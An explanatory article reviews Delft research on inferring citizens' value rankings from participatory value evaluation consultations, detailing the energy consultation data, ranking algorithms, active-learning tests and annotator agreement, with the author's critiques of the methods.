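# Estimating citizens' value preferences from participatory value evaluation: the work of Enrico Liscio, Luciano Siebert and colleagues

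## The consultations and what they record about citizens' values

Participatory value evaluation (PVE) is a form of online consultation in which citizens advise a government on policy options under a constraint, such as a budget or a fixed number of points, and can explain their advice in writing. Enrico Liscio, Luciano Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have used their answers to estimate how each participant ranks values like cost-effectiveness and self-determination.

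Liscio and Siebert are joint first authors of the group's main paper on the subject, written with Catholijn Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah. The work is also part of Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), on the wider question of how AI systems can find out what matters to the people they deal with. He has since turned to chatbots, and VU Amsterdam announced funding in *Veni Research Grant for AI Scientist Enrico Liscio* (2026) for research on systems that learn a user's values during a conversation.

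### How a PVE works

PVE grew out of a complaint about cost-benefit analysis. Economists usually price the effects of a public project by using purchases or surveys to estimate how much of their own income people would give up for them, known as their willingness to pay. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, object that people may want different things from their government than they want as shoppers. For instance, Californians voted overwhelmingly to ban battery-produced eggs when most of the eggs they bought were battery-produced. Willingness to pay also gives more weight to people with more money. A PVE instead asks participants how to spend public resources, and can count every participant equally.

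Participants see the options the government is considering, the effects of each and the limit on what the government can do. They then recommend a package that stays within the limit and explain their choice. In the first PVE, on flood protection along the river Waal, 2,900 people took part. They had 700 million euros to allocate, and at four locations they chose between only strengthening the dikes and a more expensive design that also gave the river room to flood safely. Most of those who chose for themselves picked the more expensive design at all four. Their written reasons were mainly about recreation and biodiversity, which Mouter and colleagues note usually play only a marginal role in Dutch cost-benefit analysis.

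Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, contrast participatory value evaluation with opinion polls and with contingent valuation, the standard willingness-to-pay survey. In an opinion poll, people can say whether they support a policy, but they seldom see what it would cost or have to give up one thing for another. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents say whether they would pay a given sum, often as a one-time tax, for one project. Their answers can be used to estimate the value of the whole project, but not how much each of its effects contributed to that value.

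A weakness of PVE is that participants read the information alone and cannot question anyone or argue with each other. Some scholars hold that people form preferences on unfamiliar issues only by discussing them.

### The COVID-19 consultation

Between 29 April and 4 May 2020, the Delft team asked Dutch citizens which lockdown measures the government should relax from 20 May to 20 July. A panel drawn to match the population by age and gender supplied 3,358 participants, and another 26,293 came in through a version open to everyone. They could choose among eight options:

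- visits to nursing and care homes
- reopening ordinary businesses
- reopening "contact professions", jobs at close quarters with clients such as osteopathy or tattooing
- small gatherings of young people
- lifting all restrictions for people with immunity
- lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces
- contact with direct family from other households
- reopening hospitality and entertainment

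Each option raised the pressure on the healthcare system by some percentage, and no one could recommend a package that raised it by more than 50% in total. Participants also saw estimates of deaths, lasting injuries and lost household income. The researchers varied these figures from person to person, so one participant might see that reopening the contact professions would mean 200 extra deaths among people over 70, while another saw 1,000. This variation let the researchers use a statistical model to estimate how strongly each effect influenced people's choices. They estimated that participants found preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as attractive as preventing 168 among people over 70.

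Most participants wanted some relaxation, though few would risk seriously overloading the hospitals. The average package raised the pressure by 28% in the panel and 32% in the open version. Both groups most often recommended relaxing restrictions for the contact professions, and least often for the northern provinces and people with immunity. The model can show that people like or dislike an option for reasons beyond its listed effects, but the reasons themselves have to come from the texts participants wrote. Many participants thought the northern exemption impossible to enforce, and nearly as many thought it would undermine solidarity. Mouter and colleagues summarise the underlying principle as a wish for "unity" over "division".

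Participants wrote more than 100,000 motivations, too many for the annotators to read in the week or so between the launch and the report to policymakers. They read the motivations of 2,237 people and counted how often each argument came up for only 600. Automating some of this work would therefore be useful.

### The Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation

The second consultation, in April and May 2020, was much smaller and is the one behind the value rankings. Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands, wanted help with its future energy policy after earlier projects had met public resistance. Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, reported the outcome that June. The 1,376 participants each had 100 points to divide among six options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. Liscio,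 Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, give the average points per option:

| Option | Average points |
|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead and unburdens residents | 29.05 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
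| 5. Storage: the municipality becomes the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier for the Netherlands | 4.71 |

(The averages add up to about 93 instead of 100, and the paper does not explain the gap.)

According to TU Delft's summary of the consultation, the designers meant the options to provoke reactions rather than to be concrete plans. About 44% of participants gave nothing to the market option, and 58% gave nothing to the idea of supplying the rest of the country, although younger people liked that idea better. Damage to the landscape was among the most common worries.

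After dividing the points, participants could write a motivation for each option they had given points to. 876 of them wrote 3,229 motivations, between three and four each on average, and the other 500 only divided their points. Each motivation belongs to one option, so a researcher can compare what a person wrote about an option with the number of points they gave it, and the ranking methods depend on this pairing.

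### Values and value preferences

In the name PVE, "value" has its economic meaning of what an outcome is worth to people. Liscio and colleagues use the word for an abstract standard, such as sustainability or self-determination, that justifies opinions and actions. A person's value preferences are the relative importance that person gives to the values in a list. The group represents them as a ranking with ties allowed, so for any two values, either one ranks higher or they rank equally. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since someone might find two values impossible to compare.

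A preference for a policy is different from the value behind it. A citizen might support subsidies for solar panels for the sake of sustainability or to save money, and the vote would look the same either way. A policymaker who knows only the vote cannot tell how this citizen would react to a scheme that cuts emissions but saves households no money. The practical argument for estimating values is that they should carry over to later decisions, unlike support for one particular scheme.

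The argument depends on value preferences being fairly stable, and the group's own writings differ on whether they are. The 2024 paper relies on the view that they tend to be stable over time. Yet the first proposition in Liscio's *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* is that "Value preferences are constructed at the time of the decision-making." If that is right, a ranking from the spring of 2020 is good evidence of citizens' value preferences about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân at that time, but using it for the next decision requires further argument.

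Why not simply ask people to rank their values? Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, answer that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match how people behave. They would rather work from what people choose and how they justify it. They call the whole task value inference and divide it into three steps:

1. Identification: finding out which values are relevant to the decision at hand.
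2. Estimation: working out how each person ranks those values.
3. Aggregation: merging the individual rankings into one for the group.

(Liscio's thesis cuts the task up slightly differently. It makes the detection of values in text a step of its own and treats aggregation as a matter beyond value inference.)

### Finding the values in the texts

For the energy consultation, four human annotators identified the values. They first studied some existing theories and examples of values, then marked keywords in the motivations that pointed to a value and derived the categories from the texts. After comparing their results, they agreed on 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept those with at least 250 annotations, except "necessity", which had 431. Its description was that certain technical steps "are seen as necessary for sustainable energy generation", which they judged to be neither a well-formulated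 value nor comparable with the rest. That seems fair, because a belief that a step is necessary concerns the means and doesn't specify what the person wants the energy system to achieve.

Five values remained. Cost-effectiveness is about money well spent, and nature and landscape mostly about preserving the Frisian countryside. Leadership means that someone, often the municipality, takes clear charge of the energy system. Cooperation covers residents and organisations working together. Self-determination is the chance for residents to make their own decisions about renewable energy and carry them out; one participant wanted locals to have "full say and control over their living environment". The annotators found them this often in the motivations for each option:

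| Value | Opt. 1 | Opt. 2 | Opt. 3 | Opt. 4 | Opt. 5 | Opt. 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 90 | 85 | 102 | 85 | 89 | 58 | 509 |
| Nature and landscape | 50 | 29 | 11 | 269 | 27 | 47 | 433 |
| Leadership | 349 | 40 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 458 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 131 | 35 | 17 | 13 | 31 | 307 |
| Self-determination | 35 | 305 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 391 |

Of the 458 annotations for leadership, 349 are under option 1. (Liscio and colleagues write option 3 in their text, but their table lists the figure under option 1, where it makes more sense.) Self-determination is just as concentrated under option 2, while cost-effectiveness appears under nearly every option.

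This clustering may partly reflect how the options were worded. Option 1 has "takes the lead" in its title, and option 2 has residents doing things themselves. Someone who writes about leadership under option 1 may be naming a deep commitment or paraphrasing the option, and the counts don't distinguish between these cases.

The cut from 18 values to five also leaves out more than half of the annotations, since the five account for 2,098 of the 4,433. Fair distribution of benefits and burdens, with 185 annotations, fell below the threshold. It was still one of the main themes in TU Delft's summary, largely because participants brought it up when asked about their concerns and much less when explaining their points. A citizen who cares most about fairness will still receive a ranking of the five values that does not include fairness.

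### Axies

The group has also built a more systematic method for drawing up such lists, called Axies after the Greek word for values (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021). People name the values, and software chooses which opinions they read. In exploration, the first of two phases, each annotator works alone. A language model turns every opinion into a string of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together, and does the same for each value using its name and keywords. The software then picks the opinion farthest from everything the annotators have already seen and from the values this annotator has already noted. The annotator adds a value, adjusts one or moves on, and stops when new opinions no longer change the list. A few people can therefore cover the range of a large collection of opinions without reading all of it.

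In the second phase, consolidation, the annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they decide whether to merge the two or distinguish them more clearly. For every value they keep, they write a "defining goal", a sentence on what holding that value means in this context.

The test of Axies used both consultations, with 59,461 opinions about COVID-19 and 3,221 about energy. Two groups of three annotators produced lists of 11 and 9 values for COVID-19 and 14 and 13 for energy. Two graduate students with a policy background then rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker, without knowing which consultation it came from. They rated values much higher for the consultation that produced them than for the other one. Fifty-two online workers mostly found the values clear, but rated 22.5% of the pairs in the energy lists below 3 out of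 5 for being easy to tell apart.

Agreement between the groups is harder to judge. Every value in one list shared at least some opinions with a value in the other list for the same consultation, but this is a weak test of agreement. The experiment also had no comparison group working without the software, so it does not show how much the AI contributed.

Both Axies lists for energy include a value for fairness in distribution, which one group called "distributional justice" and the other "fairness". The ranking work used the five values from the earlier annotation instead of these lists, and it covered only the energy consultation. The COVID-19 texts served only to test Axies.

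## From points and reasons to a ranking of values

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues ranked the five values for each participant in the energy consultation using the participant's points and written motivations. These can conflict. For example, a woman might give most of her points to an option that other people mainly defend as good value for money, but write only about the landscape. Her points suggest that cost-effectiveness matters most to her, while her motivation suggests that nature does. In such a choice-motivation conflict, the researchers give priority to the motivation. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) first set out the argument for doing so and the methods that the 2024 paper develops.

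### Why the motivations come first

People who rank their values differently can make the same choice, as with the solar panel subsidies, and people also make mistakes. Liscio and colleagues cite Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, who argued in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both what a person prefers and how rational the person is. Someone might give points to the market option because they want low costs and expect the market to deliver them, or because they want an unspoilt landscape and are wrong about what the market would build. To choose between these explanations, researchers need a further assumption about how people get from values to choices.

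The group takes this assumption from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that part of valuing something is treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. (This is not consequentialism, the theory that an act's consequences determine whether it is right.) Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice, who values online privacy. She may still share a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But when she and her friends discuss people who post sensitive pictures, privacy should come up. If it never counts as a reason for her, she probably doesn't value it.

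Some philosophers instead understand valuing as a kind of desire. According to Tenen's *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (2022), David Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it. Liscio and colleagues find desire too narrow, since a person can value someone's leadership skills without wanting to have them. The disagreement matters here because a desire might motivate people without entering their reasoning, in which case searching their reasons would probably not reveal it.

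The last step is that if a participant weighed her values before dividing the points, her motivation should mention the values that decided how she divided them. So if she names different values from the ones people usually connect with an option, the researchers accept the values she names. "Reasons over choices" is therefore less drastic than it might sound, because the researchers leave her points unchanged and correct their own assumption about which values she connects with the option.

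The claim that one choice fits many rankings is hard to dispute. Scheffler's view is a serious position in philosophy, but it covers less than the methods need. In his account, as Tenen reports it, a person who values something believes that it is good, is prone to certain emotions about it, sees those emotions as fitting and is disposed to treat it as a source of reasons. These conditions don't rank one value above another or guarantee that people will write down what they weighed. Scheffler also describes things people value for more than their usefulness, whereas people may value cost-effectiveness only for what they can do with the money saved. Tenen adapts the account to things valued for the sake of something else, so that gap looks fixable, but the assumption that people write down what they weighed is more doubtful.

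### How motivations can mislead

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgment it is supposed to explain. Participants in the consultation divide their points before they explain their choices, so the format does little to prevent this. Someone might choose the municipal option because it feels safe, then write about leadership because that sounds like a good reason.

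Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues against Haidt that reasoning can disrupt automatic judgments, and that these judgments may themselves reflect earlier reasoning. For example, a participant who has thought about wind turbines for years may decide in a second and still give her real reason. How often participants rationalise is therefore an empirical question that points and motivations from a single consultation can't settle.

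Liscio and colleagues respond to Haidt in a footnote. They write that they are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions, and that they treat valuing as a deliberative process in order to support and legitimise participation. The reply is reasonable for that purpose, because a municipality that asks residents for reasons ought to take those reasons seriously, however the residents reached their decisions. But it weakens the practical case for estimating values, which was that they should carry over to later decisions. A reason that a person made up after choosing, even one she stands by, may still poorly predict how she would react to the next scheme.

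A separate problem is that people leave out what seems obvious, especially when the title of an option already states it, and some write almost nothing. *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020), the master's thesis that supplied the value annotations, gives the example of a motivation that consists only of the word "Belangrijk" ("important"). It expresses no value, although the person who wrote it presumably had some.

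Whether a participant has mentioned a value is partly the annotators' interpretation. Kaptein notes that participants don't always name values explicitly, and that one annotator might record a value when 70% sure while another waits until 90% sure. Agreement between the annotators averaged 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 for leadership. So when a motivation appears to conflict with a choice, the annotator may have misread the motivation.

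A participant may also mention a value because an option threatens it. Liscio and colleagues report that the annotators recorded a value only where it supported the participant's choice. Kaptein's descriptions of the values suggest that this distinction was less clear: participants often used liveability "in a negative sense", to say that projects should not spoil their surroundings, and the entry for nature and landscape mentions horizon pollution. Nature has 269 annotations under the option of large-scale generation in a small number of places. Some participants who mentioned it may have liked the option because it spares the rest of the countryside, and others may have given it a few points despite worrying about the view.

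### The value-option matrix

To compare points with motivations, the researchers need to know which values each option stands for. They record this in a value-option matrix, a table with a row for every value and a column for every option. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it is not. For the starting matrix, they counted a value as relevant if at least 20 motivations for the option mentioned it:

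| Value | Opt. 1 | Opt. 2 | Opt. 3 | Opt. 4 | Opt. 5 | Opt. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The 2022 paper also has a 1 for cooperation under option 4, although only 17 motivations mention it there. The later version corrects this.)

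Everyone starts with the same matrix, which reflects what participants as a group wrote. Some methods then change a person's copy to fit that person's motivations. Liscio and colleagues suggest other starting points, such as an earlier consultation, the participants' own estimates of their values or a guess by policymakers.

The threshold discards a lot of information. Under option 2, 305 annotations for self-determination and 40 for leadership both become a 1.

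### Five methods and a combination

Method C uses only the choices. It scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the options for which that value has a 1 in the matrix VO, then ranks the values by score. If C is the list of points, the scores are VO × C.

Method M ranks a person's values by how many of their motivations mention each one. It ignores the points, so a motivation for a 5-point option counts as much as one for an 80-point option. M also produces many ties, because few people write more than a handful of motivations.

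The other three methods use both sources. The simplest is TB, for "tie breakers". If two values are tied and the person mentions only one of them, that value moves ahead. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who divides the points 30, 40, 10 and 20 among the first four options. Leadership and cooperation both score 80 under C, so a single mention of cooperation puts it ahead if the person never mentions leadership.

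MC is based on the idea that motivations are more relevant than choices. It starts from an existing ranking and goes through the motivations one by one. If the motivation for an option mentions a value, and an unmentioned value ranks higher, MC changes the unmentioned value's cell for that option to 0, so that value no longer receives the option's points. An unmentioned value that ranks lower keeps its 1, because it does not contradict the motivation. After the last motivation, MC recalculates the scores.

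MO deals with clashes between a citizen's motivations for different options. Suppose a citizen gives leadership as the reason for choosing option 1 and self-determination as the reason for choosing option 2. Both values have a 1 under both options, so the first motivation suggests that leadership matters more to this person and the second suggests the reverse. MO resolves the clash by removing the 1 for self-determination under option 1 and the 1 for leadership under option 2, so that each value counts only under the option for which the citizen mentioned it.

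MO can only take points away from values that the citizen has mentioned somewhere, since a clash requires a mention on each side. If this citizen gave 10 points to option 1 and 20 to option 2, leadership would lose 20 and self-determination 10, while cost-effectiveness, which the citizen never mentioned, would lose none. Penalizing only mentioned values works against the method's aim of giving motivations more weight, and may help explain why MO alone matched human judgments slightly less well than C.

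The combined method runs MO, then MC, then TB, each starting from the previous one's result. TB comes last because it changes only the ranking, not the matrix. Liscio and colleagues tried MO and MC in both orders and kept the order that gave better results.

### One citizen's ranking

In another example from the same paper, a citizen gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Under C, cost-effectiveness ranks first with all 100 points. Cooperation is second with 80, and nature and landscape is third with 70, which is every point except the 30 for option 3. Leadership is fourth with 60, the sum of 10, 20 and 30, and self-determination is last with 30.

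Suppose the citizen writes two motivations. She says she gave the market 30 points because somebody has to take charge, and an annotator labels this motivation as leadership. She says she gave 20 points to large-scale generation in a few places because it spares the rest of the landscape, and the annotator labels this as nature.

MO does not change the scores. Nature has no 1 under option 3 and leadership has none under option 4, so neither value conflicts with the other's motivation.

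MC changes much more. Under option 3, the citizen mentioned leadership, but cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank above it and also have a 1 there, so both lose the 30 points. Nature also ranks above leadership, but it has no 1 under option 3, so it loses nothing. Under option 4, the citizen mentioned nature, so cost-effectiveness loses another 20.

| Value | Score under C | Score after MO | Score after MC | Mentions counted by M |
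|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 70 | 1 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Nature now ranks first and leadership second. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation tie for third, and TB does not break the tie because the citizen mentioned neither. Self-determination ranks last. M alone would tie nature and leadership for first place and the other three values below them, so the points add some detail that the motivations lacked.

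Nature and leadership rose in the ranking without gaining points, because the values above them lost some. Two short motivations halved the score of cost-effectiveness. The citizen also gave 50 points to options 1, 2 and 6 without explaining why, and each option's points still count towards every value that has a 1 for that option.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

Liscio and colleagues' printed algorithm for MC does not quite match their description of it. In the text, MC removes a higher-ranked value only if no motivation mentions it. The printed algorithm has no such check, so it removes every higher-ranked value from the option, including one that the same motivation mentions.

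Both rules give the same result for the citizen above. But suppose she had named both leadership and cost-effectiveness in explaining option 3. Under the rule in the text, cost-effectiveness would keep its 100 points and stay first. Under the printed algorithm, it would drop to 50 points and rank third, because she also named a value that ranked lower. Anyone who wants to reuse MC should check which rule Liscio and colleagues' published code follows.

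A more basic limitation is that MC and MO can change a 1 to a 0 but never a 0 to a 1. If the same citizen had written only that she gave 30 points to the market because it lets people decide for themselves, self-determination would receive none of those points, because it has a 0 under option 3. MC would take them away from the higher-ranked values, but self-determination would still finish fourth, even though it is the only value she mentioned and the reason she gave for her favourite option. The starting matrix reflects what people usually say, so it puts anyone with an unusual reason at a disadvantage.

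The combined method reduced the average number of ones per person from 21 to 15.71. Liscio and colleagues warn that these deletions could do harm if the starting matrix had fewer ones, or if a municipality ran the procedure over several rounds and later rounds overrode earlier results.

The starting matrix also determines much of C's ranking in advance. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 under every option, so it always scores 100 and other values can at most tie with it. A somewhat higher threshold would not change this, because cost-effectiveness has at least 58 annotations under every option. Nature has a 1 wherever self-determination does, and cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does, so C can never rank self-determination above nature or leadership above cooperation. Options 1 and 2 have a 1 for all five values, so points for those options raise every score equally and do not affect the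 order. On average, participants gave those two options more than half of their points.

C is thus a weak way of using choices, and some of the combined method's corrections make up for the crudeness of the matrix rather than resolve a conflict in a participant's thinking. The method can also correct the rankings only of people who wrote something. For the 500 participants who only divided their points, it would return C's ranking, with cost-effectiveness first or tied for first.

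Finally, ones and zeros cannot record that an option harms a value. If a citizen gives 20 points to large-scale generation despite the harm to the view, C adds 20 points to nature, and if she mentions the view in her motivation, MC may raise nature further. Liscio and colleagues propose training the language model that labels motivations to distinguish values an option supports from values it damages, and using that distinction in the ranking methods. They also suggest replacing the ones and zeros with comparisons between every pair of values. This would allow for people whose preferences are circular, such as someone who puts nature above cost, cost above leadership and leadership above nature.

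## Testing the rankings and asking citizens about conflicts

Liscio and colleagues tested the rankings by comparing them with the judgments of two people who knew the energy consultation and had experience with values. The evaluators saw how a participant had divided the points and what they had written. They did not see the estimated rankings or know how the methods worked. For each of up to four pairs of values per participant, the evaluators could rank one value higher, call the two equal or answer "I do not know".

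### Agreement with human judgments

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them, which left 766. In 269 cases, both evaluators judged the same pair of values for the same participant. They agreed on 122 of these (45%), with a kappa of 0.247, which is only slightly better than chance.

On those 122 pairs, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as method C, which uses choices alone. The combined method could match at most 122 pairs, so C matched at most 46. Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31 for the same number of comparisons, using the matrix with the extra 1 for cooperation under option 4. The later paper does not explain why the ratio changed.

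Method M, which only counts mentions in the motivations, did almost as well as the combined method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the motivations, and merging them with the points adds little on this test. Liscio and colleagues expected the two methods to perform similarly, and they want other data before concluding that the combination is better.

The design of the comparison also favours motivations. The evaluators read them and C doesn't use them, so C was bound to do badly wherever a participant's text didn't fit the usual interpretation of an option. The result shows that informed readers use people's stated reasons to judge what those people value, but it can't show that the reasons are a better guide than the points, because the evaluators may have made the same assumption as the researchers.

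The researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods diverged, which distinguishes the methods efficiently but probably exaggerates how much they differ across all pairs. They then restricted the analysis to the 122 pairs on which two people agreed, which removed the hard cases. On the other 147, two people with the same information reached different conclusions, so no method could have matched both.

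Nobody asked the participants themselves. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the validity of the test and say that consulting participants would be the most effective remedy. The results support their fairly modest aim, which was to produce rankings that resemble what a human reader would infer and so might be useful feedback to give participants.

### Choosing whom to ask

The group wants future consultations to include this feedback. They propose a hybrid participatory system in which participants make choices and explain them, while AI agents estimate their value preferences and check the estimates with them. The agents focus these checks on conflicts between participants' choices and motivations. Disambiguation means resolving such a conflict by asking the participant.

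Liscio and colleagues distinguish two sources of conflict. The software may have misread a motivation, in which case the participant can correct the reading. Or the software may have read it correctly and the inconsistency is real, perhaps because the participant does not act on the values she holds. The AI agent could then invite her to reflect and let her change her points or add to her motivations. They also count it as a real inconsistency when a participant connects an option with different values than the researchers did, though this seems better described as an error in the value-option matrix.

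Questioning everyone would take a lot of people's time. The group therefore borrows from active learning, a family of techniques for choosing the examples from which a model will learn most. Their strategy runs in a cycle:

1. A language model, trained on the motivations labelled so far, predicts which values the remaining motivations mention.
2. For each person whose motivations are still unlabelled, the system computes one ranking with method C and another with method M.
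3. It measures the distance between the two rankings.
4. An AI agent asks the people with the largest distances whether the model has read their motivations correctly.
5. The model trains on their answers, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 uses the Kemeny distance, which compares rankings one pair of values at a time. Let c(j,k) be 1 if the choice-based ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts k above j, and 0 if they tie. Let m(j,k) be the same for the motivation-based ranking. The distance is

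d = ½ Σ |c(j,k) − m(j,k)|

where the sum runs over every j and k. It counts each pair twice, hence the half. A pair adds 0 if the rankings agree on it, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 2 if they put the values in opposite orders. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

Take the citizen from the earlier example, who wrote about leadership under one option and nature under another. Her distance is 12:

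| Pairs of values | Ranking from choices | Ranking from motivations | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness and cooperation, each against nature and leadership (4 pairs) | Cost-effectiveness and cooperation higher | Nature and leadership higher | 8 |
| Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and self-determination against each other, and nature against leadership (4 pairs) | One value higher | Tie | 4 |
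| Nature and leadership, each against self-determination (2 pairs) | Nature and leadership higher | Nature and leadership higher | 0 |

A third of her distance comes from ties, which arise because she wrote little, not because her points and reasons disagree. For other people the share is larger. If the model finds no values in someone's motivations, M ties all five values. Each of the ten pairs then adds 1, so the distance from any strict ranking is 10. If someone mentions only one value and their points also put it first, their distance is still 6 when the points give a strict ranking.

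Such cases are common in this consultation. Ranking five values without ties requires at least ten mentions, and the 876 people who wrote motivations averaged about 2.4 annotations for the five values. The strategy therefore tends to select people who wrote little, and Liscio and colleagues saw this when they tested it. Counting only the reversed pairs would avoid the problem, because the citizen above would score 8 and a person who named no values would score 0.

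### A simulated consultation

The researchers tested the strategy without contacting anyone. They hid the human annotators' labels, and whenever the strategy selected a participant, they revealed the labels for that person and used them in place of the person's answer.

They used RobBERT, a Dutch language model with 125 million parameters. When they trained it on all the available motivations, it reached an F1 score of 0.64. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Two English models scored at most 0.65 on translated texts.

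In each of ten runs, Liscio and colleagues set aside a different tenth of the data for testing. The model started with the motivations of 10% of the remaining participants, and the strategy then added 39 more people, or about 5%, per round. They compared the strategy with two baselines: picking 39 people at random, and uncertainty sampling, which picked the 145 motivations the model was least sure about, regardless of who wrote them.

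The three strategies did not differ significantly. All came close to the full model's F1 score after using about 30% of the motivations, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. With about 15% of the motivations, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but the gap was too small to support a conclusion.

Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the rankings depend mostly on how many motivations the model labels correctly, and on such a small dataset all three strategies trained it about equally well. The second is that the distance between C and M may be a poor guide to which citizens are worth asking. Even with the human labels, the two rankings were 8.0 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

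The second explanation looks more serious. The language model wasn't used to produce the 8.0, so its labelling errors can't be the cause. Ties explain some of the 8.0, and the matrix probably explains more, because it keeps cost-effectiveness at the top of C's ranking even for people who never mention money. Asking participants whether the model has labelled their motivations correctly wouldn't fix the ties or the matrix.

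The strategy may also be less efficient than the comparison suggests. All three approaches did about equally well for the same number of motivations, but this one collected fewer motivations from each person, so it would have to question more people to do as well. Liscio and colleagues add that, because it selects extreme cases, it could train the model on unusual or noisy answers.

Labelling errors had an encouragingly small effect on the rankings. Rankings based on the fully trained model's labels were, on average, 1.88 away from those based on the human labels. But the model had been trained on those same motivations, so the error would probably be larger on new texts.

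The paper suggests that an AI agent could instead approach people whose points differ most from the average, or those with the most ties in their estimated rankings, though the second group overlaps with the people the strategy already picks. It also suggests that the agent could ask a participant directly whether one value matters more to her than another, or let her edit the ranking. The last two options seem more promising to me than a better selection rule, because they could reveal errors in the matrix as well as in the labels.

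### What makes a label correct

The simulation treated the annotators' labels as the truth. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same consultation co-authored by Siebert and Liscio, shows how much such labels can depend on who assigns them. The researchers had five computer science students label 50 of the motivations using 54 values based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, then merged the values into 20 categories.

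The students agreed on the values barely more than would be expected by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two annotators) of 0.0144. They agreed moderately on the topic of each text, with a kappa of 0.514, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain their disagreement about values.

The task also made disagreement more likely, because the students were instructed to give their own perspective and had 54 labels to choose from. By contrast, the annotators for the ranking work, whose kappa averaged 0.42, had chosen their categories together.

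Dobrinoiu and colleagues then tried to predict each student's value labels with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Given only the text and the list of values, the model averaged an F1 of 0.217 across the five students. Adding the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for that text and nine similar ones raised the average to about 0.35. The best result, for the student who knew most about value theory, was 0.444, up from 0.228. Adding only one of the four kinds of label did not help overall.

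The gain suggests that some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences in how people read texts, which a model can partly learn. But the method needs a person's other labels for the same text, and it predicts how that person interprets the text as a reader. To rank a citizen's values, a municipality needs to know what the citizen meant when writing, and disambiguation would at least involve asking them.

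Agreement elsewhere varies widely with the texts and the task:

- In *Whose Values?* (2025), the ratings that different people gave to the values in social media posts had an average rank correlation of only 0.201.
- Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked pairs of annotators to pick the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten. They chose the same one 62.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.582.
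- *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 for two people who labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o.

Low agreement is therefore not inevitable, but citizens' short motivations may be harder to label than texts selected by researchers or written by a model.

RobBERT and Llama 3.1 8B are small by the standards of 2026, and newer models can do considerably better on clear cases. In the Russian test, Gemma-4-26B named the reference value first for 85.9% of the texts, compared with an average of 68.3% for 20 models. However, the researchers kept only texts on which two other AI models agreed, which probably made the task easier.

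Larger language models are not necessarily better at identifying values. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested models on finding 19 values in sentences from news articles and political manifestos. A model with 184 million parameters, trained on labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.314, with each value weighted equally. The best of three models with 12 to 123 billion parameters, not trained for the task, reached 0.241. These larger models date from 2024 and 2025 and were given no examples, so Yeste and Rosso call their scores a floor.

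When ranking citizens' values, the direction of errors matters as well as their number. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models misclassified universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to you) in 29.5% of cases, but made the reverse error in only 2.9%. Errors that run in one direction do not cancel out over many participants. If a model regularly labelled self-determination as cooperation, it would place cooperation too high in many citizens' rankings.

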